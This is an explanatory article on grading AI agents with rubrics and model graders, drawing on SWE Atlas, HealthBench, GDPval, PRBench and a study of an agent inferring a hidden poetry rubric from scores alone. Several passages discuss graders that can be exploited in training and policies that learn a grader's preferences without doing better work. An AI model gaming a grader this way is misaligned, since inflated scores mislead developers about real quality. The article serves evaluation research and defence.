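*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) combines tests and rubrics to evaluate coding agents. Software engineers wrote 284 tasks of three kinds, and an agent passes a task only if it meets every condition for that kind.

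| Task | Program check | Rubric condition |
|---|---|---|
| Restructuring code (70 tasks) | Existing behaviour still works and new hidden tests pass | Every essential criterion, such as removing obsolete code |
| Writing tests (90 tasks) | The agent's tests pass on working code and fail when the relevant code is disabled | Every criterion on covering the required cases |
| Answering questions about code (124 tasks) | None | Every criterion |

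For test writing, a model grader also checks that the agent's list of new tests is accurate. Criteria such as documentation provide extra information but do not affect whether the agent passes.

The rubrics made the largest difference on restructuring tasks. Eight models, all run with the same basic agent software, would each have passed 60% to 80% of these tasks on tests alone, but passed only 10% to 39% under the full rule. Many had left old definitions in place or done only part of the restructuring. Tests of behaviour cannot detect this, because code that hasn't been restructured still behaves as before. The best overall score was 43.5%, from GPT-5.4 with its developer's own agent software, though newer models have since replaced it.

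Requiring a solution to meet every criterion makes the result sensitive to grading errors. If a task has ten essential criteria and the grader wrongly fails each one 2% of the time, about 18% of perfect solutions will fail. Three experts reviewed each task, and the researchers removed any criterion that at least two experts considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

The rule would also make a poor training reward. One task is to explain why an email-forwarding service sometimes sends replies to the wrong user, and a full answer needs three demonstrations on the running software. GPT-5.4 carried out two of them precisely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the cause but tested only one reply, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only read the code. All three failed under the rule, so they would all get the same reward. A developer could keep the strict rule for evaluation and train on the share of criteria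 met.

### Testing whether step credit works

If a shop considers it unacceptable for an agent to invent a cause, even when the customer gets her refund, the reward has to penalise doing so. This holds however well agents trained only on results perform. Whether grading steps helps an agent learn to produce better results is a separate question, which experiments can settle.

A useful experiment would be to train three copies of a policy with the same grader and criteria, changing only how the reward is divided. For the first copy, the reward would be spread evenly over the attempt. For the second, it would go to the steps the grader cites, and for the third, to steps chosen at random. If the third copy did as well as the second, any advantage the second had over the first could not come from identifying the right steps.

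Researchers could also check the grader's citations directly. They would restart a sample of attempts just before a step the grader blamed, let the agent try something else, and have experts judge the finished work without knowing which version they were reading. If replacing blamed steps improved the work more often than replacing other steps, the citations would help identify which steps made the work worse.

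The comparison should also account for cost. Grading in DRACO's main set-up cost $1,607 for 100 training steps. Developers who graded only results could spend that money on more attempts at each task. If the extra attempts closed the gap, developers would have little reason to grade steps except where conduct matters in itself.

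## How to tell whether a higher score means better work

Several experiments proposed above end with experts judging finished work without knowing which policy produced it. Reusing the training grader would be far cheaper, but the grader would repeat its mistakes. If it accepts "We'll put this right" as an offer of both remedies during training, it will accept the phrase in the final test as well. Testing the policy on new complaints doesn't help, because the grader will misread the replies to them in the same way.

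Reusing the rubric causes a similar problem, because even a perfect grader would give attempt D full marks under the manager's original criteria. A fair test therefore needs a grader and a standard that were not used in training.

### What independent checks can catch

| Check | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Graders from other model families, with the same rubric | Criteria that the training grader wrongly marks as met | Anything the rubric leaves out, and mistakes that all the graders make |
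| Capable graders without the rubric | Padding, false promises and other faults that the rubric leaves out | Tastes that model graders share, such as their preference for AI prose |
| People who took no part in the training | Shared tastes of model graders, and faults that matter to users | Rare faults, and faults that reviewers lack the records to detect |

Mahmoud and colleagues could tell grading errors from gaps in the rubric because they combined the two kinds of model check. Changing the grader alone may reveal little. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) used one model to add errors to medical answers written by OpenAI's o3, then scored both versions against HealthBench's rubrics with several graders. Every grader's scores separated the original answers from the corrupted ones only modestly, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Since no grader did much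 better than the others, the main weakness was probably in the rubrics.

Human reviewers also need the right evidence, such as the shipping records when they judge attempt A.

### Measuring agreement

Before relying on a model grader, a developer can compare its verdicts with people's. For example, a service manager and the model grader could check the same 100 criteria.

| | Manager passes | Manager fails |
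|---|---|---|
| **Grader passes** | 60 | 10 |
| **Grader fails** | 10 | 20 |

Their raw agreement is the share of criteria on which they give the same verdict, here 80%. Some of that would happen by chance. Each of them passes 70% of the criteria, so if they gave their verdicts at random in those proportions, they would both pass 49% (0.7 × 0.7) and both fail 9% (0.3 × 0.3), which makes 58%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

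kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement corrected for chance is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. The two graders achieved roughly half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

The correction matters most when one verdict is common. Physicians passed 77% of the cases in HealthBench's validation data. A grader that passed everything would therefore match a physician's verdict 77% of the time, almost as often as two physicians matched each other (about 78%). Its kappa would be 0, while the physicians' would be a little under 0.4. Kappa can also differ when raw agreement is the same. When Borgohain and Mariathas had three models sort criteria into types, the models agreed 80% of the time, like the manager and the grader above. But one type was so common that chance agreement was 65%, and a version of kappa for several graders was only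 0.43.

Another common measure is macro-F1. For each verdict, F1 is twice the number of times both graders gave it, divided by the sum of the two graders' counts for that verdict. In the example, F1 is 120/140, or 0.86, for passes and 40/60, or 0.67, for fails. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.76. A grader that passed everything would score 0.41.

None of these measures shows whether a grader's errors come from passing bad work or failing good work. One of the graders that Mahmoud and colleagues considered for training, Qwen3-30B-A3B, agreed with their reference panel on 61.9% of medical verdicts, wrongly passed 37.1% and wrongly failed 1.0%. A grader that was too strict could agree with the panel equally often, but a lenient one is easier to exploit in training.

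### How human disagreement limits a score

Suppose one answer in every pair is better, and each expert independently identifies it 82% of the time. Two experts will then agree about 70% of the time (0.82² + 0.18²). A grader that was always right would agree with any one expert only 82% of the time, so a grader that agreed with an expert 95% of the time would have to share some of that expert's mistakes.

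The score also has a ceiling. Even if a model's work were better in every pair, these experts would record a win rate of only 82%. Taking the majority verdict of three experts would raise the ceiling to about 91%. METR adjusted for the same problem in code, where maintainers were inconsistent.

This reasoning assumes that when experts disagree, some of them are mistaken. If they differ in taste, neither answer is really better, and a 60% win rate means only that these experts chose the model's answer 60% of the time. Collecting more votes would make that percentage more precise, but it still wouldn't measure correctness.

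### HealthBench

HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians. To validate its grader, GPT-4.1, 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements about whether responses met particular criteria. The grader reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 against these judgements. Borgohain and Mariathas report that it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, with both rates between 55% and 75%. However, the physicians judged only 34 general criteria that many conversations share. Most of the benchmark's criteria apply to a single conversation, and this validation did not test the grader on those.

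*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on conversation-specific criteria while adapting 79 of the conversations for Japan. Two physicians graded the same responses separately and agreed on 75.6% of 911 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.51. A group that included physicians then settled the disagreements. All nine model graders matched the settled verdicts better than the two physicians matched each other. The best, Qwen3.8-27B, had an F1 of 0.851, compared with 0.756 for the physicians.

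This comparison favours the models, because settled verdicts contain less random error than a single physician's verdicts. If each physician independently matched the settled verdict 86% of the time, the two would agree with each other about 76% of the time. The physicians may therefore have been about as accurate as the best grader.

The project also found faults in the rubrics themselves, which better grading could not fix. In a conversation from Brazil about chest pain, the translated rubric required the answer to give Brazilian emergency numbers. None of 54 responses met that criterion. When the physicians replaced the numbers with Japan's 119, 48 of the same responses met it. More than a third of the problems the team corrected were already in HealthBench. One criterion deducted 8 points for correct first aid, and one rubric awarded 7 points for advice to stop a medicine and deducted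 10 for the same advice.

These errors barely affected the rankings. The 18 models ranked in much the same order under the translated and adapted rubrics, with a rank correlation of 0.817. Yet rewording a criterion changed 17.7% of the verdicts on identical responses, compared with 7.3% for regrading unchanged criteria. A stable ranking is therefore weak evidence that the individual verdicts, which training depends on, are right.

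### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's test of professional work, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and one is to draw a stage plan for a touring band. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which.

Each comparison took more than an hour. Each model made three attempts at every task and three experts judged each attempt, which comes to 1,980 comparisons per model, or roughly 2,000 hours if experts made each one separately. To offer a cheaper alternative, the researchers trained a grader based on GPT-5. They measured agreement as the average of

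1 − |H − A|

where H is the expert's verdict and A is the grader's. Each is 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the professional's is better and 0.5 for a tie, so a tie against a win counts as half agreement. The grader agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed 70.8% of the time. A grader that always answered "tie" would score at least 50% on this scale. Measured from there, the trained grader achieved about three-quarters of the experts' agreement.

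The grader was less reliable on work by the more capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models often favour their own answers. Both kinds of agreement were highest for weak models, whose work is easiest to tell from a professional's, so a grader validated on one generation of models may do worse on the next. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 tasks that the grader could not grade reliably, and they still recommend expert comparison.

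### PRBench

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 tasks in law and finance, with 19,356 criteria written by 182 professionals. Two experts and three models graded responses from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks. The table gives each grading model's average agreement with the experts, and the experts' agreement with each other.

| Grader | Kappa | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
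| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did slightly better than the second expert by kappa and slightly worse by macro-F1, so the data don't show that either is better or worse than a person. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it cost less to run.

Experts also reviewed the rubrics and agreed on the validity of 93.9% of them. This figure is raw agreement, so it is not directly comparable with the kappas, but it suggests that lawyers and financiers find it easier to accept a criterion than to agree on whether an answer meets it.

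### The benchmarks in late 2026

In the original GDPval results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. A later conference summary of *GDPval* puts the best model at about 74%. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, produces more recent rankings with its own version, in which models compete with each other and a panel of model graders picks the winners. Its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gives Claude Opus 5.5 a rating of 1,866, Muse Wonder Full 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 1,856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the order of the three could be due to chance. The ratings also don't show how any of these models compares with a professional, because the benchmark doesn't include professionals' work.

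HealthBench now has a successor for clinicians' questions, HealthBench Professional, which *InclusionMed* (2026) describes as 525 cases with rubrics developed by physicians. Artificial Analysis adjusts scores on both tests for length, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It grades the new test with GPT-5.4 but still grades the original with GPT-4.1. Keeping an old grader makes new scores comparable with earlier ones. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, switching to GPT-5.1 as the grader lowered the share of criteria marked as met for all 11 models tested, though GPT-5.2 stayed in first place. But an old grader's faults also remain, and it may now be grading models far more capable than itself.

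None of the 18 models that Hisada and colleagues tested on the Japanese version came close to a perfect score. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored highest, at 0.627, and the average was 0.451. On the hardest PRBench tasks, the best scores in November 2025 were 0.39 in finance and 0.37 in law. Artificial Analysis uses a legal benchmark from the company Harvey and has added a safeguard against incomplete rubrics. Graders check each document against its sources, and work that meets every criterion still scores 0 if it contains a material invention.

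To reduce favouritism towards related models, Artificial Analysis also uses graders from three companies in its test of long business projects, choosing one at random to decide each comparison. If one grader gives its own family a 9-point advantage and the other two give it none, the average advantage is 3 points. Random choice doesn't reduce a bias that all three graders share, such as a 9-point advantage for AI-written prose over human prose.

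### Learning a hidden rubric from its scores

In *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (June 2026), Girit, Shor and colleagues at the company Fulcrum tested how much an agent can learn about a hidden rubric from scores alone. They used a poetry task with three models.

1. An agent writes instructions for composing poems.
2. Claude Haiku 4.5 follows the instructions and writes a batch of poems on different topics.
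3. Claude Opus 4.6 scores each poem against a rubric that the agent cannot see.
4. The agent studies the poems and scores, then revises its instructions. It can repeat this until it has used up its budget of scores.

At the end, the same judge scored poems that Haiku wrote from the final instructions on new topics. The researchers expressed the result as

(final score − score with no guidance) ÷ (score with the rubric visible − score with no guidance)

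so 0 means that the agent learned nothing useful and 1 means that it did as well as a writer with the rubric in view. They used five rubrics, each based on a poet's style, and ran each agent three times per rubric. Average results improved as the budget grew, though Fable 5 stopped improving at the largest budget.

One Fable 5 run used a rubric based on Milton, the hardest of the five. Generic instructions to write like a skilled poet scored 3.3. The agent tried contemporary free verse (3.0), traditional formal verse (3.4) and high Romantic verse (4.1), then looked for features that the best-scoring poems shared and tested each one separately. Its final instructions scored 6.19 on new topics, which closed 91% of the gap. The agent used 478 of the 1,000 scores it was allowed.

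The results on new topics show that the agent had learned the judge's general preferences instead of memorising what worked for particular poems. This doesn't mean the poems were better, because the judge was the same and no people compared them. An evaluation needs a new grader or standard to protect against learned preferences, since new tasks only protect against memorised answers.

A developer can do the same thing without intending to. Each time a team tests a version of its policy and keeps the changes that raised the scores, it learns something about the evaluation grader. Random error adds to the problem. If a team tests 20 equally good versions and each score has a random error of 1 point (one standard deviation), the highest score will average about 1.9 points above the true value.

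Fulcrum's rubrics gave partial credit, so each correct guess about the style raised the score. Returning only a pass or fail for the whole batch would reveal less, as would limiting the number of tests. It is safest to use one grader for routine decisions and keep another, preferably a group of people, for a single test at the end. If the team changes the policy because of that final test, the team needs a fresh test.

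### Whether model graders can replace people

The most obvious reason to use a model as the grader is cost, and another is consistency. A developer can store an open-weight grader and apply it unchanged to next year's policy, while a panel of experts will have changed by then. Three runs of Hisada and colleagues' main grader had F1 scores between 0.845 and 0.852, though individual verdicts varied more. Supporters also point out that people are an imperfect standard, and that good model graders agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

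Critics answer that a model grader's errors can do more harm than physicians' errors even when agreement rates are equal. In the HealthBench data, the identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so few physicians were consistently much stricter or more lenient than others. Their errors largely average out over many cases, but a single model's biases do not. Suppose a developer compares two policies on 1,000 tasks. Random errors will typically move the win rate by less than 2 percentage points. A bias toward long answers that changes the winner in 5% of pairs can move it by 5 points, however many tasks there are.

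A second model may not reveal such a preference either. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to grade GDPval tasks. Three small models, including this one, agreed with each other on 72.3% to 77.2% of comparisons. But the grader was checked against human experts on only 32 comparisons and matched them on 23, so its true rate of agreement with experts could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%.

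Two statistical tests set a clearer condition for replacing human graders with a model. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person's verdicts and the model's match those of the remaining people. It allows for the model's lower cost and supports using the model if it outperforms at least half of the people. The same people must grade every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement by repeatedly drawing groups of human verdicts, replacing one verdict in each group with the model's, and checking whether agreement within the groups falls. About 100 items are often enough.

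Both tests use what people agree on as the standard, so they can't detect a fault that people also miss. Their results also apply only to answers like those in the sample, so a grader might pass when tested on ordinary replies to complaints but fail when tested on replies from a trained policy.

That difference suggests an experiment that could settle much of the dispute. Researchers would save a policy at several stages of training. At each stage, at least three experts with access to the relevant records would judge the same blind comparisons. The researchers would plant errors in some answers to measure what the experts miss. They would also have model graders not used in training judge the same pairs, and would run the replacement test separately for each stage.

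If the models passed at every stage, found the planted errors as often as the experts did and chose the same version of the policy for release, developers could reasonably use them in place of people for that kind of work. If the models passed only the early stages, developers could use them for routine checks but would still need people to decide on release. The experiment would have to cover several kinds of work. Researchers would also need to repeat it as policies improved, because capable models were harder for both GDPval's experts and its grader to judge.
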